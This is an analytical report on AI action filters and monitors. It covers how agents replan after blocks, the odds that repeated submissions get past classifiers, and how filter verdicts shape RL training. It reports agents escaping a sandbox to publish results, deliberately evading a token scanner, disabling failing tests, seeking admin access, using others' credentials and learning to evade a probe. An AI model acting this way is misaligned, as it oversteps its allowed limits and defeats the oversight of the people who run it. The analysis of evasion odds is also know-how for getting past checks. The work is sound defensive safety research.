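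How much selection a reward model can withstand also depends on how much data it was trained on. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. They tested this using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true reward, smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion as proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted with an R² between 97% and 99%, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the model's distribution.

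Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n when individual outputs are rare, so their rule implies that the number of draws, n, can grow about in proportion to M. The rule concerns average gain, and they derived it for normally distributed rewards. But an action filter has to prevent rare, very large losses, and a developer who follows the rule could still select an action that causes one.

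### Capping the selection on purpose

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit the score's influence because the score may be wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

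A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average harm that the utility function leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution, or ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer. Taylor also proved that if all anyone knows about this harm is its average under the base distribution, no other strategy gets more expected utility with the same worst-case limit on average harm.

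In the report example, the actions that pass the filter can serve as the base distribution.

| Rule for choosing among allowed actions | A′ | B | C | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling only | 2.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 4.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 5.7% | 94.3% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.1 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | −10 |

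A mild quantilizer works better than either extreme here because it drops the unhelpful C while A′ is still rare. But it does not detect that A′ is harmful, and each reduction in q raises the share of A′ by as much as the cap allows. Best-of-n has a comparable cap of n, so ten draws can amplify a rare action about as much as a 0.1-quantilizer can.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more powerful than its base model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. The table partly supports this, since halving q from 1 to 0.5 doubles the share of A′. The gain can still be worth the risk, depending on how bad A′ is. If A′ had a value of −100 instead of −10, resampling alone would beat both quantilizers.

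Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization's guarantee applies. He splits an agent's true performance into the reward its designers wrote down and an unstated part. The guarantee holds if there is a limit to how much the unstated part can add to performance, even if it can subtract a great deal. If the unstated part has no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution comes with a guarantee. The harm from an action the filter misses subtracts from performance, so a filter seems to fit the case where the guarantee holds.

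Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it and performed poorly by the true measure. Quantilizers outperformed them in all three environments. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. One of those two was a pinball game, the only environment in which the guarantee applied.

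Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent behind an action filter makes many choices in a row. The cap applies to each choice separately, so with q = 0.1 a particular pair of consecutive actions can become 100 times as likely. A particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely, which is too loose a limit to be useful. The effect of resampling also compounds, but slowly when the filter rarely blocks. At auto mode's rate on ordinary traffic, the factor after a hundred consecutive actions is only about 1.5. To cap selection meaningfully over a long task, a developer would have to apply the cap to whole plans.

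### Submitting the same action again

Unlike the filters discussed so far, one built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same action, because such models usually choose their output partly at random. A blocked action may then pass on a later try, so the search doesn't need to find a similar action.

If the filter allows action a with probability v(a), resampling produces a in proportion to p(a) × v(a). Suppose A in the example passes 17% of the time, which is auto mode's miss rate on real overeager actions. A would then make up 6.8% of the actions that run, and A′ 2.7%, so the harmful share would rise from 2.9% to 9.5%. Best-of-10 would run one of the two in 52% of tasks, up from 18%, because the filter has several chances to let A through by mistake and A has the highest score.

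The same assumption gives an alarming result for an agent that simply repeats itself. If each submission of a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of getting through within three submissions would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Three submissions is a realistic number, since auto mode steps in after three consecutive blocks.

However, repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent. The 17% is the share of a set of different actions that got through, which doesn't mean each action had a 17% chance. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent, sometimes because it took approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Whatever misled the classifier is still in the transcript when the agent submits the action again, so the classifier will probably make the same mistake. Likewise, if it blocked an action because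 nothing resembled consent, it will probably block that action again.

The opposite extreme from independence is that 17% of harmful actions always pass and the other 83% never do. Three submissions then succeed 17% of the time, the same as one. The true success rate lies between these two cases if each action has its own chance r of passing, which stays the same from one submission to the next. The average chance of success within k submissions is then 1 − E[(1 − r)ᵏ], where E is the average over actions. For a given average r, this is largest when every action has the same r, so 43% is an upper limit if the true average is 17%.

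| Submissions | Every action passes 17% of the time | Chances vary widely | Verdicts never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 28% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 60% | 17% |

The third column assumes that r follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.17 and 0.83, so r is near 0 for many actions and near 1 for a smaller number. A block then suggests that the action's r is near 0, so the chance that the next submission passes falls to 8.5% after one block and 5.7% after two.

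Anthropic's account of auto mode gives no pass rate for resubmitted actions, so it doesn't show which column is closest. A developer could find out by running the classifier many times on each action in a test set. A filter could also store its verdict and return it whenever the agent submits the identical action in the same context. The agent would then gain nothing by repeating the action, but false blocks would also become permanent.

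### Many attempts across many cases

The slow growth in the third column resembles a pattern that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Earlier studies let language models try each test problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average failure rate (strictly, the negative logarithm of the average success rate) fell as a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ, in the number of attempts k. But for a single problem with success probability r on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − r)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster.

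Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. The failure rate for each case fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and only the average followed the power law. The average falls slowly because, after the easy cases have succeeded, most of the remaining failures come from cases with tiny success rates. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of success rates r near zero behaves like r^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception that fits this explanation. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

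In the third column of the table, b is 0.17, and ten times as many submissions cut the share of actions still blocked by only about a third. A developer who extrapolated from the first few submissions using a single average rate would greatly overestimate the later successes. A developer could also underestimate them, because an action that fails 100 times in testing might have a success rate of zero or of 0.5%, and the difference is large over thousands of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they could predict the exponent better by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates than by extending the curve, with an error about ten times smaller on synthetic data.

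Limits on retries within one session don't prevent attempts from adding up across sessions and users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that kind of total for models that receive very many queries. If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

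The same formula works for a filter if pᵢ is the chance that it allows harmful action i. With 10,000 harmful actions that each have a one in 10,000 chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 63%.

A small test set usually lacks the most dangerous queries, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries it does contain. They measure pᵢ for each test query, including queries that almost never produce the bad output, and keep the ten highest values. They transform each value to −log(−log p), fit a straight line against the logarithm of its rarity, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution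 to all the data.

Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a forecast depends heavily on which queries were in the test set. In these tests, Jones and colleagues considered only adversaries who do not adapt, and they assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Resampling meets that assumption because every draw comes from the same agent in the same state, but the assumption fails when an agent reads why an action was blocked before proposing another.

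## How an agent replans after a block

In resampling, the software discards a blocked proposal and draws another, and the agent never learns of the block. In replanning, the agent reads the verdict and uses it to choose its next action. A single block can then lead the agent to drop a harmful approach, or to go straight to a gap in the filter that resampling would probably have needed dozens of draws to reach.

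### From a block to the next proposal

Replanning starts when the software around the agent writes the filter's verdict into the agent's context, the text that a language model reads before producing its next output. In Claude Code, the verdict appears in place of the command's output. In the running example, the filter blocks action A, which would deliver a report but expose it to outsiders. The agent cannot tell from the block alone whether the filter blocked A because of the exposure, the destination or the tool, or by mistake. It has to infer the reason, and its next proposal depends on what it infers.

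Resampling leaves the allowed actions in their original proportions. Replanning draws the next proposal from p(a | h, r), where h is the task history, including the blocked action, and r is the verdict with any reason given for it. This distribution can differ from the original by any amount. Best-of-n sampling makes an action at most n times as likely, but a single block can turn A′, the nearest unblocked action, from a rare proposal into the most likely one.

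If the agent concludes only that this route is closed, it looks for another way to reach the same readers and proposes A′ 60% of the time. If it concludes instead that outsiders must not see the report, it drops A′ and either delivers the report safely (B) or asks the user (C). These probabilities are assumed, like the earlier ones.

| Response when the filter blocks A | A′ | B | C | Chance that A′ runs, over all tasks | Expected value to the user |
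|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 2.9% | 4.5 |
| Agent avoids the exposure | 0% | 65% | 35% | 2.0% | 4.7 |
| Agent avoids only the blocked route | 60% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 2.1 |

The last two columns include the 70% of tasks in which the agent's first proposal isn't A and the filter blocks nothing. An agent can do worse than blind resampling by misreading a small share of blocks. With these numbers, if the agent avoids only the route after about 5% of blocks, A′ runs more often than under resampling. At about 8%, the expected value also falls below resampling's.

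An agent can also understand the objection perfectly and still propose A′ because it maximizes only the task score. Let v be the probability it assigns to A′ passing the filter. If another block costs nothing, the agent can try A′, which scores 9.5, and fall back on B, which scores 7, so any v above zero makes the attempt worthwhile. If another block would end the task and hand it to the user, which scores 2, the attempt pays only if

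9.5v + 2(1 − v) > 7,

so v has to exceed two thirds. A limit on blocks can therefore discourage such an agent before it reaches the limit, provided it knows that the limit exists.

### What Claude Code and Codex do after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to respect the boundary in good faith. Anthropic says the agent should look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. Anthropic lets the agent continue because some blocks are false. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 tool calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical, but if the agent can continue, a false block requires only one retry.

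Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that restricts network access and the files it can change. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch. After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the instruction is that Codex must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround, indirect execution or circumvention of the policy. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

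This is close to the distinction between a nearest-unblocked action and a safe alternative, but "outcome" is ambiguous. B also ends with a delivered report, so an agent that took the first part literally would give up both A′ and B. The second part permits B but leaves the agent to judge what counts as safer.

Both products also stop an agent that keeps running into blocks.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
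|---|---|---|
| Consecutive blocks allowed | 3 | 3 |
| Total blocks allowed | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | Returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present | Interrupts the turn |

A turn in Codex is the agent's work in response to one message from the user. Claude Code's total count of blocks never falls during a session, so at the 0.4% false-block rate, false blocks alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 tool calls on average. Codex drops old denials from its count. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so Codex's limit of ten denials in fifty reviews is about 22 times the denial rate on ordinary work.

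These limits cap the number of attempts, but several attempts may be enough to get a harmful action through. The earlier figure of a 43% chance within three submissions assumed independent verdicts. That assumption is more plausible when the agent proposes a different harmful action each time than when it repeats an identical command. It is still doubtful, because if the user never consented to the harmful effect, the classifier may block every variant for that reason.

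### Who decides that a solution is acceptable

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex continues after a denial and finds "an acceptable solution in more than half of cases." They illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex performed 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex then continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

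They don't explain who judged the solutions acceptable or by what standard, and they don't give the number of denials behind "more than half". They label the snapshot illustrative, so it can't supply the missing information. Even if its seven denials were a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true rate from 25% to 84%.

If "acceptable" means that the reviewer allowed the next attempt, every successful nearest-unblocked action counts as a recovery, and a more dangerous agent can score higher than a safer one. In the example, the agent that avoids only the blocked route would have a recovery rate of 90%, because the filter allows both A′ and B. The agent that avoids the exposure would have a rate of only 65%, because it asks the user more often.

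The rate would be more reassuring if someone had checked the effects of the later actions independently of the reviewer. OpenAI may have done this, but its post doesn't describe it. Auto-review missed about 10% of a set of synthetic overeager actions, so its approval alone doesn't show that a solution was safe. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops Codex after repeated denials partly to make such attempts less likely, but they don't report how many attempts the monitoring found. Anthropic writes that Claude usually finds another path after a false block, but gives no figure.

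Blocks are rare per action but not per session. In the snapshot, seven in 10,000 actions were blocked. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of auto-mode sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, according to Anthropic. How an agent typically responds to a block therefore affects a substantial share of long tasks.

### Denials with and without an explanation

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of different responses from a filter. Their filter checks every tool call against 45 rules written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In one condition, the agent learned only that the denied call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule it had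 broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Each model attempted 278 tasks per condition.

| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions later completed legitimately | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |
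| Episodes with an executed call that a judge flagged | 5.6% | 6.5% |

An action counts as legitimately completed only if the agent first met the missing requirement, for example by obtaining the customer's confirmation. The increase from 34 to 48 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the difference in solved tasks may well be (p = 0.13). The largest model improved most, from 3 recoveries to 10. With or without feedback, the smallest model recovered 5 actions and repeated the denied call after 22% of denials.

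Recoveries are rare partly because many denied actions should never have gone ahead. Of 1,613 policy denials, 344 concerned an action that the agent had already completed or that the policy ruled out altogether, so the right response was to make no call. Another 185 needed the customer's approval, and 298 needed an earlier step, such as verifying the customer's identity. The repeated calls also show that these small models often made little use of the block. Submitting the same call again is closer to resampling than to planning, so these results are weak evidence of how a stronger agent would search for another route.

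LeanGuard's own verdicts can't reveal nearest-unblocked actions either, because the filter stopped every call that its formal rules forbid. Any harmful action that ran was one the rules don't cover. To look for such actions, Sankar and colleagues had the largest Qwen model judge the executed calls against the benchmark's full written policy. It flagged 75 episodes with bare denials and 88 with feedback, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.30). When they audited the 88, they found real violations that the formal rules missed, including premature transfers to human staff, but also mistakes by the judge and faulty records of customer consent. They don't report how many flagged calls came after a denial, so the higher count doesn't show that agents used the feedback to find gaps in the rules.

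*KAIJU* (2026) argues that an agent which sees why a filter rejected a command can rephrase it, try other tools or probe the policy's limits. In its design, the agent makes a whole plan before the filter checks it, and a blocked step produces only a generic error. The LeanGuard comparison suggests that withholding the reason has drawbacks, since agents that got no explanation repeated themselves more and recovered less often. A generic error also hides the refusal, so an agent might treat it as a technical fault and look for a way around it in good faith.

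At the other extreme, *MENTOR* (2026) proposes an exact call that the rules would allow, either a repaired version of the blocked call or a required earlier step. The paper contrasts this with DynaGuard, a filter whose language-model judge explains its blocks but sees only the calls that ran. In one case, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row from Google's Gemma 4, each time because the agent supposedly had to ask the user for confirmation first. Claude Code and Codex would both have intervened after three consecutive blocks.

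Sankar and colleagues tested a similar kind of repair on recorded denials. Their software searches for a nearby call that preserves the user's intent and proves that the rules allow it. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by an argument value, and most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The software produces safe alternatives only if the rules cover every relevant harm, because the same search would just as readily return a harmful call that the rules fail to prohibit.

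Explanations also can't help with actions the filter fails to recognize as unsafe. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary desktop tasks, each altered so that a tempting shortcut would do damage while a safe path remained. In one, the agent had to clear YouTube entries from a browser history without deleting other entries. When the filter blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could revise its proposal up to twice before the task ended. Without the filter, 17 tasks ended unsafely and 28 safely. With it, 15 of those 17 still ended unsafely, one ended safely and one reached the retry limit. One task that had ended safely without the filter also reached the limit, so the number of safe outcomes stayed at 28.

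### Obstacles that no filter created

Agents also replan after ordinary failures. In Anthropic's upload incident, the agent turned to a public site because of a technical failure, before auto mode had blocked anything. The filter then ended the agent's search for another way to upload. The case shows how an agent can arrive at a harmful action by continuing after an obstacle, but it is not evidence of a search for ways past the filter.

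Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long coding agents continue when only outside help can solve the problem. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults such as a read-only file system, an unreadable source file or a missing dependency. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help, which came on average after 7.5 steps of an 80-step budget. Across eight model configurations and 19,371 runs, the agents collected the necessary evidence in 98.6% of runs with such faults, yet in about a third of these runs they continued until the budget ran out.

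In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By the fifth step it had enough evidence to stop, but it went on to retry the edit, attempt to gain administrator access and disable the failing test. Chen and colleagues counted requests of this kind, including attempts to guess or read credentials and to weaken existing tests. Every one they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

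They then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them that this was an acceptable way to finish. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an undesired request after the evidence was in fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. In the four-action example, the tool made C more attractive relative to A′. It worked well for Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 but hardly at all for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. Agents also handed off some tasks they could have completed. A handoff may still leave the user with work to do, since 35.7% of the agents' reports only partly described their progress and what they had verified.

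How long an agent persists also depends on the kind of obstacle. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents worked under security restrictions and encountered at least one in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for those that hit a privilege restriction. On the tasks that the restrictions affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many denials as successful ones, though a hard task could cause both the failure and the denials. The counts of denied operations don't distinguish repeated attempts from new approaches.

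Developers report that their newest models sometimes go around restrictions. Lim and Neo collect examples from the 2026 system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic describes "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to circumvent restrictions to achieve a user's goal. In one, the model bypassed a block on a version-control program. OpenAI describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the user's authorization to keep a task running, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, describes "excessive proactiveness" when that model runs into minor problems. These descriptions don't include how often a model takes another harmful route after a block.

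Lim and Neo come closer with their own tests, in which they continued 100 real coding sessions with three models and arranged for each session to run into trouble. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file, but the attempt returned a read-only error. A judge checked whether the agent made the file writable or changed it by another route. GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid credentials lay in a nearby file, and the models used them in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Across all scenarios and models, the rate of unwanted behavior ranged from 1% to 94% and depended much more on the scenario than on the model.

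An agent can't tell from a read-only error whether someone locked the file on purpose. When Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's standing instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. This suggests the first two models had bypassed it largely because they didn't interpret it as a prohibition. That is encouraging for filters that tell an agent not to work around a block, although a standing instruction at the start of a project may carry more weight than a message in the middle of a task.

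*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested an unenforced notice. Agents logged in to a server to check its free disk space and saw a message denying access to AI agents, although their credentials still worked. Claude Code agents stopped even when their prompt claimed that the owner had authorized the check, because they treated the server's notice as more authoritative.

Agents can also become less compliant over the course of a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that rarely defied a constraint at once. As obstacles accumulated and the prompt stressed urgency, they began to describe a hard rule as a negotiable guideline and then broke it. In the same deadlock without the urgency, they refused and explained that no compliant option existed. If this pattern holds for action filters, an agent's tenth response to a block may be worse than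 its first, which is an argument for low limits. However, the finding comes from a qualitative reading of case studies, and the obstacles were not blocks by a filter.

### A model that persisted for an hour

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some OpenAI staff were using internally. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often continued and looked for ways to act outside it.

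During an evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox prevented external access, but after about an hour the model found a way around the restriction and published its submission. Earlier models had given up on that step.

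OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. By the time the submission was closed, the effect the sandbox was meant to prevent was irreversible.

The conflict between instructions explains why the model tried to publish, but not why it overrode the sandbox, since the restriction on external access was strong evidence that the instruction mentioning only Slack applied. Unlike an action filter, a sandbox enforces fixed limits instead of judging each proposed action, but the sequence still meets all three conditions for nearest-unblocked behavior. The model still aimed to publish after it was blocked, kept searching, and found an available action that served that aim better than posting to Slack would have.

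OpenAI's second example involves something closer to a filter. The model was working on a problem for which other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to get those solutions from the evaluation system. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model correctly inferred what had triggered the block and deliberately worked around the scanner to pursue the same end. It stated this intent in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. That makes the behavior easier to catch, at least for a monitor that reads the agent's prose, but auto mode's classifier would not have seen those comments.

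### When allowed steps add up to a forbidden outcome

OpenAI concluded from the second example that a sequence of actions can produce an outcome nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable, because the effect of an action depends on earlier actions. Suppose an agent saves a confidential report in a folder that only employees can open, and the filter rightly allows it. Later the user asks the agent to share some slides from the same folder with a contractor, and the agent gives the contractor access to the folder. The filter allows that too because it matches the request, but the contractor can now also read the report.

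Two actions can be harmless separately but harmful in sequence. If H measures the harm of a sequence of actions, then in such a case H(a₁) = 0 and H(a₂) = 0, but H(a₁, a₂) > 0. A filter that judges a₂ by itself will miss this harm, however accurate it is on single actions. The agent needn't intend any harm. Searching for another way to reach its goal makes such sequences more likely, because a block on the direct route removes one action and leaves every indirect route open.

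Claude Code and Codex both give their filters some of the history. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat a chain of joined commands as one action and to examine the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier and now runs. But the classifier doesn't see the commands' output, and edits inside the project never reach it. Codex's reviewer sees a compact transcript that includes some tool results, but it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. A harmful sequence could include steps that neither filter examines.

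OpenAI paused the long-horizon model and added a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also built new evaluations from the incidents, made the agent's actions easier for users to see, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which it had tended to lose. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran.

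### Repeated patches or iterative deployment

OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model to a limited group, observes it and corrects problems before expanding access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. Its existing evaluations had missed these failures, which it found through limited, monitored use while it could still pause the model. OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on the new evaluations made it behave more safely in actual use, and it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

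Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected to the lesson it drew. He thinks iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, which he believes is that the model pursues its task even against its instructions and the user's obvious wishes. If they instead "patch the marginal issue over and over", he argues, that problem will eventually cause serious harm. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause, and he reads the replay as evidence that OpenAI now catches more attempts while the model still makes them.

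Mowshowitz's objection closely follows the logic of Yudkowsky's story, in which each new penalty works until a more capable system finds an option it doesn't cover. He adds that an agent that can see what a system flags, and suffers no consequences for failed attempts, will eventually find something the system doesn't flag. Limits on repeated blocks address part of this problem, and he agrees that giving each session only a few attempts delays this outcome. He would also permanently withdraw a model that keeps trying to circumvent its restrictions, as an employer would dismiss a person who did the same.

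Not all of OpenAI's changes were patches of the kind he criticizes. The monitor and the session controls don't change the model's aims, but the additional training was meant to reduce its tendency to take unauthorized actions. Separating the effects of these changes would require knowing how often the model tried to get around restrictions before and after them, including in situations unlike the recorded incidents. OpenAI reports what its safeguards caught and missed, but not how often the model made such attempts.

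## How a filter's verdicts enter training

A developer can also use the filter while training the agent, so that its verdicts change the reward, the data or the outcome of an episode. The agent then retains what it learns from a block after the task ends. It may learn to avoid the harm or to take a route that the filter misses.

### How a reward changes the policy

In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, the attempts are the model's own, so it can find by chance a strategy that appears in no human demonstration. One such strategy could be a way to get past a filter.

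In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the example of the agent that must deliver a report, suppose an allowed action earns its task score and a blocked action earns 0. A group of 16 attempts might contain five of A (the blocked exposure), six of B (the slow, safe delivery) and five of C (asking the user). The average reward is 3.25, so B has an advantage of +3.75, C has −1.25 and A has −3.25. If A′, the exposure that the filter misses, replaces one C, the average rises to 3.72 and A′ gets an advantage of +5.78, the largest in the group.

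The update for each attempt is roughly its advantage times ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's own weights. The verdict enters only as a number inside the advantage, so the trainer doesn't need a gradient through the filter or any access to its workings. A filter can therefore exert the same pressure whether it is a set of rules, another company's model or a human reviewer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a plain penalty was enough for a model to learn to evade a probe that read its internal activations.

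### Four ways to use a verdict

A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter flags an action. The action may still run, for instance in a training sandbox, so a flagged A earns 10 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 2, A earns 8, which is still more than B's 7. B earns more than a flagged A only if the penalty exceeds 3, but A′ earns more once the penalty exceeds 0.5. Wong and colleagues distinguish a fixed penalty above some threshold from one proportional to the monitor's score. A proportional penalty gives the policy more information because it also ranks actions below the threshold by how suspicious they look. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies this general approach to tool-using language agents, with safety rewards and a judge model's verdicts in the training loop.

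A block can also end the episode with zero reward. This still discourages A, because zero is below the group's average. If a block instead subtracts 10 points, the average in the group without A′ falls to 0.125 and C's advantage changes from −1.25 to +1.88, so training now reinforces asking the user. If the block does not end the episode, the reward covers everything the agent did, including what it did after the block. An agent that proposes A, is blocked and then succeeds with A′ receives 9.5, and the update reinforces that whole sequence.

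Some filters replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to record the result for training:

- the proposed action, with the reward that the replacement earned
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty
- the replacement, with its own reward
- both the penalized proposal and the replacement

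Suppose the filter runs B whenever the agent proposes A. If the trainer credits A with B's 7 points, both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not push the policy toward B and it may go on proposing A indefinitely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, where many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one and earn the same reward. A penalty for proposing A makes B the higher-scoring proposal. If the trainer records only the replacement, B gets the credit, but the algorithm must be able to learn from actions that its current policy did not choose.

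Finally, the developer can remove flagged episodes from the data, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Without the five attempts at A, the group's average is 4.73, and A has no advantage, positive or negative. In a simple policy that stores a separate preference for each action, the preference for A does not change, and A's probability changes only because the other preferences do. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate the remaining episodes, the model moves toward the distribution that resampling produces, in which A disappears.

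The filter allows both A′ and B, so none of these methods trains the policy to prefer B, except a proportional penalty when the filter happens to rate A′ as more suspicious.

### The boundary argument

It is tempting to conclude that training pushes an agent to the very edge of what a filter allows. The argument has three premises:

1. Actions form a continuous space, the allowed region is closed and bounded, and the score has no sudden jumps.
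2. The filter blocks the highest-scoring action.
3. The score has no local peak inside the allowed region, meaning at a point with only allowed actions around it.

The best allowed action therefore lies on the edge of the allowed region. If it were inside, every nearby action would also be allowed and none would score higher, so it would be a local peak, which the third premise rules out. The second premise isn't necessary, but it shows when the third is likely to hold. If the score has a single peak and the filter blocks it, no peak remains inside the region.

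Suppose an agent deletes old files to free disk space, and the filter blocks deletions above 50 gigabytes. If the score rises steadily up to 80 gigabytes, the best allowed choice is exactly 50. But if 20 gigabytes are temporary files, deleting only those might solve the problem and score 7. Deleting more slows the user's programs, so the score falls before it climbs back to 6 at the limit. The best choice is then 20. A separate safe peak like this moves the best choice away from the filter's limit only if it scores higher than every allowed action at the limit. If deleting 50 gigabytes scored 8, the best choice would be 50 again.

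Actions at the edge of what the filter allows can also be harmless. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human stopped a Space Invaders agent from shooting one of its own barriers. The agent then stayed just to the left of that barrier, where it incurred no penalty. An edge action does harm only where the filter allows harmful actions. Training makes this more likely when the score rises toward the blocked peak, because the highest-scoring action the filter allows is then often the one closest to that peak.

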